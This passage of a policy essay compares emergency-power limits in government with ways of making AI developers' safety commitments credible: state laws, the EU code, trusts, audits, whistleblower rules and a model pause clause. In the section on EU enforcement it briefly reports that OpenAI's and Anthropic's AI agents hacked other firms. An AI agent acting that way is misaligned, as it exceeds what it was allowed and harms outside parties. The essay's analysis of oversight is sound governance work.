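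Ackerman's reply, *This Is Not a War* (2004), argues that the fight against terrorism is not a war. Presidents were already claiming wartime powers against terrorists, and a war on terrorism has no obvious end. If presidents were going to claim exceptional powers anyway, he preferred powers with an expiry date.

### The case for deferring to the executive

Two other American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, think such schemes misunderstand how governments behave in a crisis. Posner's *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11* defines the "deference thesis" as the view that legislatures, courts and other institutions should defer to the executive's policy decisions during national security emergencies. The executive can act faster and in secret, and usually knows more about the threat than a judge does.

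Posner and Vermeule predict that legislatures and courts will defer to the executive in a crisis, whatever the constitution requires. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* compares the aftermath of the September 11 attacks with the 2008 financial crisis. In both, Congress gave the executive large new powers, and politics constrained the government more than law did. For example, the House of Representatives rejected the first version of the 2008 bank rescue, but four days later it passed a revised version that gave the Treasury up to $700 billion.

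Stephen Holmes, another legal scholar, objects that an executive bound by rules will make better decisions in a crisis, because people under pressure make mistakes. Posner reports that critics of deference compare a national emergency to a hospital emergency room, where doctors and nurses follow a protocol because they have no time to think everything through. A supporter of deference can answer that protocols suit familiar injuries, and that nobody has rehearsed for a new kind of attack. But many emergency rules require people to check facts, such as a patient's blood type, and those rules matter at least as much when the situation is new. The mistake in the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic was the kind that such rules are meant to prevent.

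Other institutions sometimes give way to the executive in an emergency, but not always. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, courts, legislatures and regional governments in many countries restrained national leaders, and some courts insisted that governments follow the proper procedure for declaring an emergency. Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, in which Posner revisits a book he wrote with Vermeule, summarises their view that an American president faces only weak checks from Congress, the courts and the states. In the pandemic, however, the states were a strong check, since governors decided when most businesses closed and reopened.

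Ackerman and his opponents disagree more about the sixth month of an emergency than about the first week. He accepts that the president has to act alone at first. The argument from speed weakens over time, because a legislature that has had six months to study a threat is no longer too slow to judge it. The argument from secrecy stays strong for longer, so his scheme depends heavily on giving the opposition access to documents.

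### Comparing emergency constitutions

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, built an index of six constitutional features to compare emergency powers across many countries. Three features determine how hard it is to declare an emergency: who may declare one, who has to consent and which events qualify. The other three are whether the executive may then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media. Each feature gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is most favourable to the executive, and the index is the average.

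About nine countries in ten have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt, and these fall into six broad types. A constitution that makes emergencies easy to declare but grants no extra powers would score 0.5 overall, and so would one with strict conditions and sweeping powers. The economists therefore also calculate separate averages for how easily an emergency can be declared and for the powers it grants.

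They later used the index to find out whether emergency powers save lives. They chose natural disasters because a government cannot invent an earthquake as a pretext. Their data covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with as many as 1,511 observations, each for one country in one year. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(killed) = α + β ln(affected) + γ(index) + other factors.

The number of people affected is a proxy for the size of the disaster. The other factors include income, population, type of government and deaths in the previous year. If extra powers help a government respond, fewer people should die in a disaster of a given size, so γ should be negative for the half of the index that measures those powers.

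More people died in disasters where the executive stood to gain more from an emergency, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. How hard it was to declare an emergency made no significant difference overall, although more people died in earthquakes and floods where declaring one was easy. In severe disasters, countries that offered the executive more powers also saw more violations of basic rights such as freedom from torture.

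The economists suspect that governments use disasters to pursue other aims. But the results were much the same whether or not a government declared an emergency, and unused powers cannot have directly caused deaths. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect the kind of country that adopts such a constitution. The findings are better evidence that broad powers don't save lives than that they cause deaths. In a later book, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) still write that very little is known about how effective states of emergency are.

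### What happened to the PATRIOT Act's expiry dates

Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism. To limit the risk of abuse, Congress set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*.

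The other two sections had a longer history. Liu (2021) traces it, along with the history of a related provision from 2004, in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, Section 215, let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. Congress extended these powers at least eight times, once for only five weeks.

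Renewal became difficult after 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. The provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015. A day later Congress restored them in a law that also placed new limits on surveillance. They expired again on 15 March 2020, and Congress had not renewed them when Liu wrote a year later. The government could keep using them, however, in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

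The 2006 renewal would probably have failed under Ackerman's ladder. The House approved it by 251 votes to 174, ten votes short of 60 percent of its members, although the Senate's vote of 89 to 10 would have been enough at any step. This is only a rough test, because members might have voted differently under a higher threshold, and Ackerman designed the ladder mainly for detention.

The expiry dates gave Congress repeated chances to reconsider the law, but legislators made real use of them only after a leak revealed how the government was using it. The agency had already shut down its telephone records programme in 2019, so it had less to lose, which may also explain why Congress let the last provisions lapse.

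Legislators can also use an expiry deadline as leverage. On 12 June 2026 another surveillance power, Section 702, was hours away from expiring for the first time after a failed House vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributes Democratic opposition to Trump's choice of a new intelligence chief. Ackerman's ladder would give small minorities even more leverage of this kind. A lapse would have had little immediate effect, because a court authorises the surveillance for a year at a time and collection can continue until that period ends (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

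### A waiver that ended and one that did not

In March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would not penalise some companies for missing routine pollution monitoring and reporting during the pandemic. To qualify, a company had to show that COVID-19 had prevented it from complying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*.

At first the waiver had no clear end date. Democratic legislators, several states and the agency's own inspector general objected to this and warned of more pollution (Wilner, 2020, *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August*). At the end of June the agency set an end date of 31 August, and it kept to it (Crowe & Dunlevy, *EPA Terminates COVID-19 Temporary Policy on Enforcement Discretion*). The pandemic was far from over and the agency could have extended the waiver by itself, so ending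 it did not require a separate decision-maker. Most companies had probably also learned to operate under pandemic restrictions by August, which made the old rules easy to restore.

The Jones Act waiver of 2026 has lasted much longer. The Jones Act of 1920 reserves shipping between American ports for vessels that Americans build, own and crew. On 17 March the government suspended it for hundreds of kinds of cargo at the Defense Department's request, after the war with Iran had disrupted oil supplies. *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026* (Lewis, 2026) describes the terms. The waiver was already the longest in the law's history when the administration extended it by 90 days in August, according to MarineLink's *Trump’s Revised Jones Act Waiver Gets Mixed Reception* (2026). In November the administration added another 90 days (Schuler, 2026, *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*). If the waiver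 runs to the end of that extension, it will have lasted about eleven months.

When the administration renewed the waiver in August, it replaced the blanket exemption with a review of each voyage. American shipbuilders and their allies in Congress had complained that the waiver was hurting the industry. The deadline gave them a chance to push for narrower terms, but not enough power to end the waiver. The oil disruption was also continuing, and renewing an exception is reasonable if the reason for it still holds.

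### When the threat turns out to be smaller

Sometimes the reason for an emergency effort disappears, or never existed. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon.

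The project sped up after the discovery. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he thought the reason for the work had gone, but his colleagues stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

By then the project had other purposes. Officials wanted to end the war with Japan, some were thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had spent about $2 billion. These may have been good reasons to continue, but they were not the reason that had justified the race, and no procedure required anyone to reconsider the decision. Secrecy also made the question harder to reopen, because few people working on the bomb knew what the intelligence mission had found. The news that Germany was no longer a threat did affect some of those who heard it. In July 1945, about 70 scientists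 in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender.

The missile gap was similar. American officials learned in 1961 that they were ahead, and they stopped speaking of a gap but kept building missiles. Without the correction they might have built even more, since some Air Force commanders had wanted several thousand. In both cases, the corrected estimate changed what people said about the threat more than the programme itself. By then the programmes had budgets, staff and supporters that did not depend on the original threat.

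### What helped the limits hold, and how far companies differ

Limits held best when emergency powers expired unless someone acted to continue them. Roman dictators could not renew their terms, and the last temporary provisions of the PATRIOT Act expired because Congress did not renew them. But automatic expiry was not enough where the same people could easily renew the powers, as in Israel, or make them permanent, as Congress did with 14 sections of the PATRIOT Act in one vote.

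Informed opponents with a reason to object also helped the limits hold. Snowden's leaks made renewal of the surveillance powers contentious, and an inspector general could criticise the EPA from inside the agency. Even when the emergency is real, such opponents can get the exception narrowed. In securitization theory's terms, a renewal vote means the speaker must persuade the audience again, after the first fear has faded.

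These are a few well-known cases, and none of them shows what would have happened without the limits. Some limits may have held because governments no longer had to give up much to obey them. The same doubt applies to AI companies, which may keep a safety commitment only as long as they give up little by doing so.

Companies also differ from states in ways that make the comparison less encouraging. A company that restores a strict safety rule may lose customers to a rival that hasn't, a risk governments don't face when they restore civil liberties after an attack. Most companies have no internal opposition party, and no court will hear a complaint that a voluntary promise lapsed. A board that wants an exception can usually rewrite the rule itself, while a president cannot amend the constitution alone. In other respects a company is easier to restrain than a state, because it has no army,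 its employees can resign, and governments can pass laws that bind it.

The largest difference is in what can be undone when an exception expires. A state can release a detainee or stop a wiretap, although it cannot give back the lost time. If a company waives a test and publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them within hours, and restoring the test a month later will not recall the copies. Even a one-day limit can therefore be too long for such a waiver, though six months was short enough for a Roman dictator.

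## What binds an AI developer when pressure rises

A company that cannot take back a mistaken release needs safety promises that hold under pressure. Economists call such a promise a credible commitment. Others can believe it because whoever made it will still have to keep it, or will still want to, when breaking it becomes tempting.

### Why some promises hold

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has reason to expect a fight. A negotiator can do something similar by staking their reputation on one position or by sending an agent who has no authority to concede.

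The political theorist Jon Elster took his example of self-binding from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears and ignore his orders until the ship had passed. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster doubted that constitutions work this way, because their authors often bind other people instead of themselves and a society has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. A board that can repeal its own rule has a similar problem, but a company does have outsiders, such as regulators and courts, who could hold it to its commitments.

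Douglass North and Barry Weingast described a case of this in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings had forced subjects to lend them money and then delayed repayment, so lenders were wary. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise and spend money, and many of the government's lenders had allies there. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast took as a sign of new trust. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades. Lenders may not believe a promise until the government has kept it through several crises.

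These accounts suggest four questions about any safety commitment: who can waive it, how fast, with what penalty, and who would know. The White House pledges of 2023 do badly on all four. A company could ignore its pledge at once, without a penalty, and nobody had the job of checking. In Wang and colleagues' study of these pledges, OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, far above the average. Such a wide spread suggests that signing did little by itself, although the study didn't compare signatories with companies that never signed.

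### The duty to follow a framework and the freedom to rewrite it

Three American states now make some of these promises legal duties. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If the developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) create almost the same duty.

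All three laws also let the developer change the framework. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a model that can plan cyberattacks until a certain filter works. A company that releases the model without the filter has broken the law. If its board deletes the requirement on Monday and the company releases the model on Tuesday, it can argue that it followed its framework. The company then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public might not learn of the change until four weeks after the release.

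The attorney general could reply that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, though the statute does not settle this. Hiding the change would also be risky, because the company's release report must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework, and the law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance.

A company is much safer if it announces a change openly. SB 53 requires a justification only for a "material modification", which the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). No official has to approve the justification and the law sets no standard for it, so a company could write that its rivals have weaker safeguards.

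The duty may not cover the best-known promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, as OpenAI has done with its own governance framework. A company can therefore put its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. Enforcement may encourage this, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

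The fines are also small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in under half an hour. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could be fined $600 million, or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2026 |
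| Who can rewrite the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, within limits |
| Who learns of a change, and when | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days |
| Required outside check | None | None | Annual audit | Outside evaluators |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |

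According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's law gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, an advantage the table does not show. The office may require developers to send it their frameworks directly, and it could ask for more information after a serious incident. California's attorney general would need a new law to add such duties.

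SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law overrides it. A Pentagon contract could therefore release a developer from a duty that its board could not lawfully ignore.

Outsiders know little about how SB 53 has worked in its first year. Reports of serious incidents are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

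### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes it harder for a company to weaken its safety commitments. A company that signs the code may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and if necessary hold back or recall the model.

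The company writes its own test of what is acceptable, but has to justify the test and include a safety margin. Every revision needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and the revised framework must be "at least state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a safeguard its rivals still used would have trouble meeting that standard. If all the leading companies dropped the safeguard, the standard might no longer require it.

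Before release, the company must also send the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. Officials can then check whether the explanation still holds when conditions have changed.

A company that refuses to sign the code, or leaves it, is still bound by the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with compulsory duties.

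The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, the office may demand documents, test a model, order safeguards, impose a fine or ask a company to withdraw a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

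The AI Office soon used these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, though lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered that conduct (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

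So far this shows that European officials will ask questions, which companies may have doubted, but not that they would order a company to withdraw a popular model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in these first months will determine whether companies treat the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

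California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework, according to the American law firm Akerman. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the State Assembly, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. The auditor must describe every deviation it finds, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license the auditors (DLA Piper, 2026).

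The Illinois bill, in the version before final passage, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which is a familiar weakness in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

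An honest auditor could also pass a company that had gutted its framework, because the audit checks compliance with the current law and framework. And since the audit is annual, a company might waive a test in February and not be audited until the following January.

Embedded evaluators can notice such a change within days. While working at Anthropic, METR's staff identified an acceleration that they thought the company's own report had understated. But Anthropic controlled the arrangement and decided what METR could publish. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor.

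The European code gives evaluators somewhat more independence. Companies that sign it must give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. But this access begins once a model is on the market, so evaluators can't use it to check beforehand whether releasing the model would break a promise.

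### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to give the power to bind the company to people who do not profit from its growth. Its trustees are not allowed to directly hold Anthropic's shares, and they elect a majority of the board, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure. This gives them more power than an advisory committee. However, the seven co-founders control just over half the votes on almost everything else, and the terms that give the trust its power can be changed.

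The trust has less control over the safety policy, because the directors only have to consult the trustees before changing it. The trustees could respond to a bad change by electing different directors, but that would be slow and would probably happen after the release in question. Their veto over some Risk Reports does not cover the policy.

The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have lacked the power to stop it. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice. Requiring the trustees to publish it would place little burden on the company and would give readers a second opinion on every change to its commitments.

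### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors and trustees depend on employees to tell them where to look. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Judges can also order a company to stop the retaliation while the case is pending. Illinois has similar protections, but the amended New York law has no whistleblower section.

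California's added whistleblower protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team has to rely on older, more general laws. It also covers only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate, so it doesn't protect an employee who goes to an outside evaluator.

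That omission could matter in disputes like one at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

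The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company needs rules for confidential material, especially material that could help someone steal a model or attack a computer system. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious with an evaluator if they do not know what they are allowed to say. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised evaluators access like an employee's. To make that promise credible, a company could give evaluators and staff a written list of what they may discuss, and let someone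 outside management decide disputed cases.

### Contracts, liability and promises that depend on rivals

A developer can put a safety commitment in a contract with someone who can sue if it breaks the promise. For example, it could promise a large customer that it will not release a model before certain tests. But the customer can waive the promise, perhaps in return for a discount, and the public might never know. Contracts therefore work best when a breach would harm the other party and that party has no reason to settle quietly.

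Liability for harm can restrain a developer even if it has promised nothing, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but only up to the amount an insurer would cover.

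Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, which may be why Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The law does not punish a company for making a dangerous decision if the company describes it accurately.

A promise can also depend on rivals' promises. Most competitor clauses let a company do less when its rivals do less, but a clause can also require it to do more when they do more. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's current policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and no more expensive. A company could similarly promise to pause once three named rivals had signed the same promise. No company would then risk stopping alone, and each signature would make the next one more valuable.

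If a promise takes effect only once every leading developer has joined, a single refusal can block it. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several never have. A promise that required only most of the leading developers to join would be easier to bring into effect, but it would leave those that signed exposed to competition from those that hadn't.

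### An emergency clause for a pause commitment

A pause commitment without any exception could prevent a company from using a model to stop a disaster. Anthropic's 2023 policy recognised this, but its exception for an extreme emergency had no independent decider or expiry date. A stricter clause might read as follows:

1. Trigger: The company may ask to suspend the pause only if it has evidence that severe harm to the public is likely within 60 days and that the paused model could substantially reduce it. A rival's release, or a loss of revenue or market position, is not enough.
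2. Decider: Three people with no financial interest in the company, whom its managers cannot dismiss, must decide within 72 hours. If they do not decide, the pause continues.
3. Scope: The panel may allow only the uses needed to reduce the harm. It may not allow general release, publication of the weights or training of a more capable model.
4. Time limit: The exception lasts 14 days. The panel may renew it once, by a unanimous vote.
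5. Publication: Within 24 hours the company publishes the decision, the votes and the reasons. It may withhold dangerous details from the public but must give them to a regulator.
6. Return: When the period ends, the company shuts off the access and the pause resumes without a further decision.
7. Amendment: A change to this clause, or to the pause commitment, takes effect 90 days after publication.

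Suppose the company has paused a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and its safeguards need eight more weeks. On 1 March a rival releases a similar model with weak protections. The chief executive asks the panel for permission to release too, warning that customers are leaving and that the country may fall behind. The panel refuses because neither reason meets the trigger.

On 6 March, criminals use the rival's model to attack hospitals. The company shows the panel that its own model can find the same flaws before the criminals do. On 8 March, the panel lets a few dozen security teams use it. The permission runs until 22 March, and one renewal extends it to 5 April.

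The safeguards will not be ready until 26 April, so the hospitals' defenders would lose a useful tool for three weeks while the attackers kept theirs. A longer limit would avoid this but could also increase the harm from a false alarm. One compromise would let a public regulator, but not the company or its panel, approve further extensions.

The clause also has to keep the board from escaping a pause by abolishing the commitment. If the directors voted on 2 March to abolish it, the change would take effect on 31 May, five weeks after the safeguards were due. The vote would gain them nothing unless the safeguards were more than five weeks late. The notice period therefore has to be longer than the delay the company is likely to want to escape.

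The directors could still ignore the notice period. If the clause were part of the company's framework under SB 53, that would be a violation, but a fine of $1 million would hardly deter them. The clause would be stronger if it were in the company's charter and any change required the trustees' agreement. However it is drafted, waiting eight weeks while a rival sells a similar product would still cost the company money, and the company would have to accept that cost or break its promise in public.

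### Whether strict promises backfire

Critics of strict promises argue that a company under enough pressure will abandon the whole policy, including the parts it could have kept, and that other companies will see this and promise less. Anthropic's experience gives the argument some support, and it led Williams and Freund to prefer openly revising a promise over leaving in place one that nobody would follow.

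One answer comes from trade agreements. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that governments sign more ambitious agreements, and stay in them longer, if they can temporarily suspend an obligation by accepting a penalty. The penalty must be large enough to stop governments from using the exception whenever it is convenient, but small enough that they don't leave the agreement when they come under pressure.

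The American steel tariffs of 2002 are an example of such an exception ending. President George W. Bush imposed the tariffs for three years under a rule for sudden surges in imports. In November 2003, the World Trade Organization's judges ruled that the tariffs did not meet the rule's conditions, and the European Union prepared to retaliate. The independent ruling and the credible threat of a penalty led Bush to lift the tariffs the next month, 15 months early, and the United States stayed in the organisation. An AI developer's panel could issue such a ruling, but a government, or rivals who had made the same promise, would have to impose the penalty.

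The worry that companies will promise less is harder to answer. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, but it allows the framework to be vague. Legislators could require every framework to state at least one measurable condition for stopping and the notice the company must give before changing it. A careful company would then no longer be at a legal disadvantage for making a precise promise.
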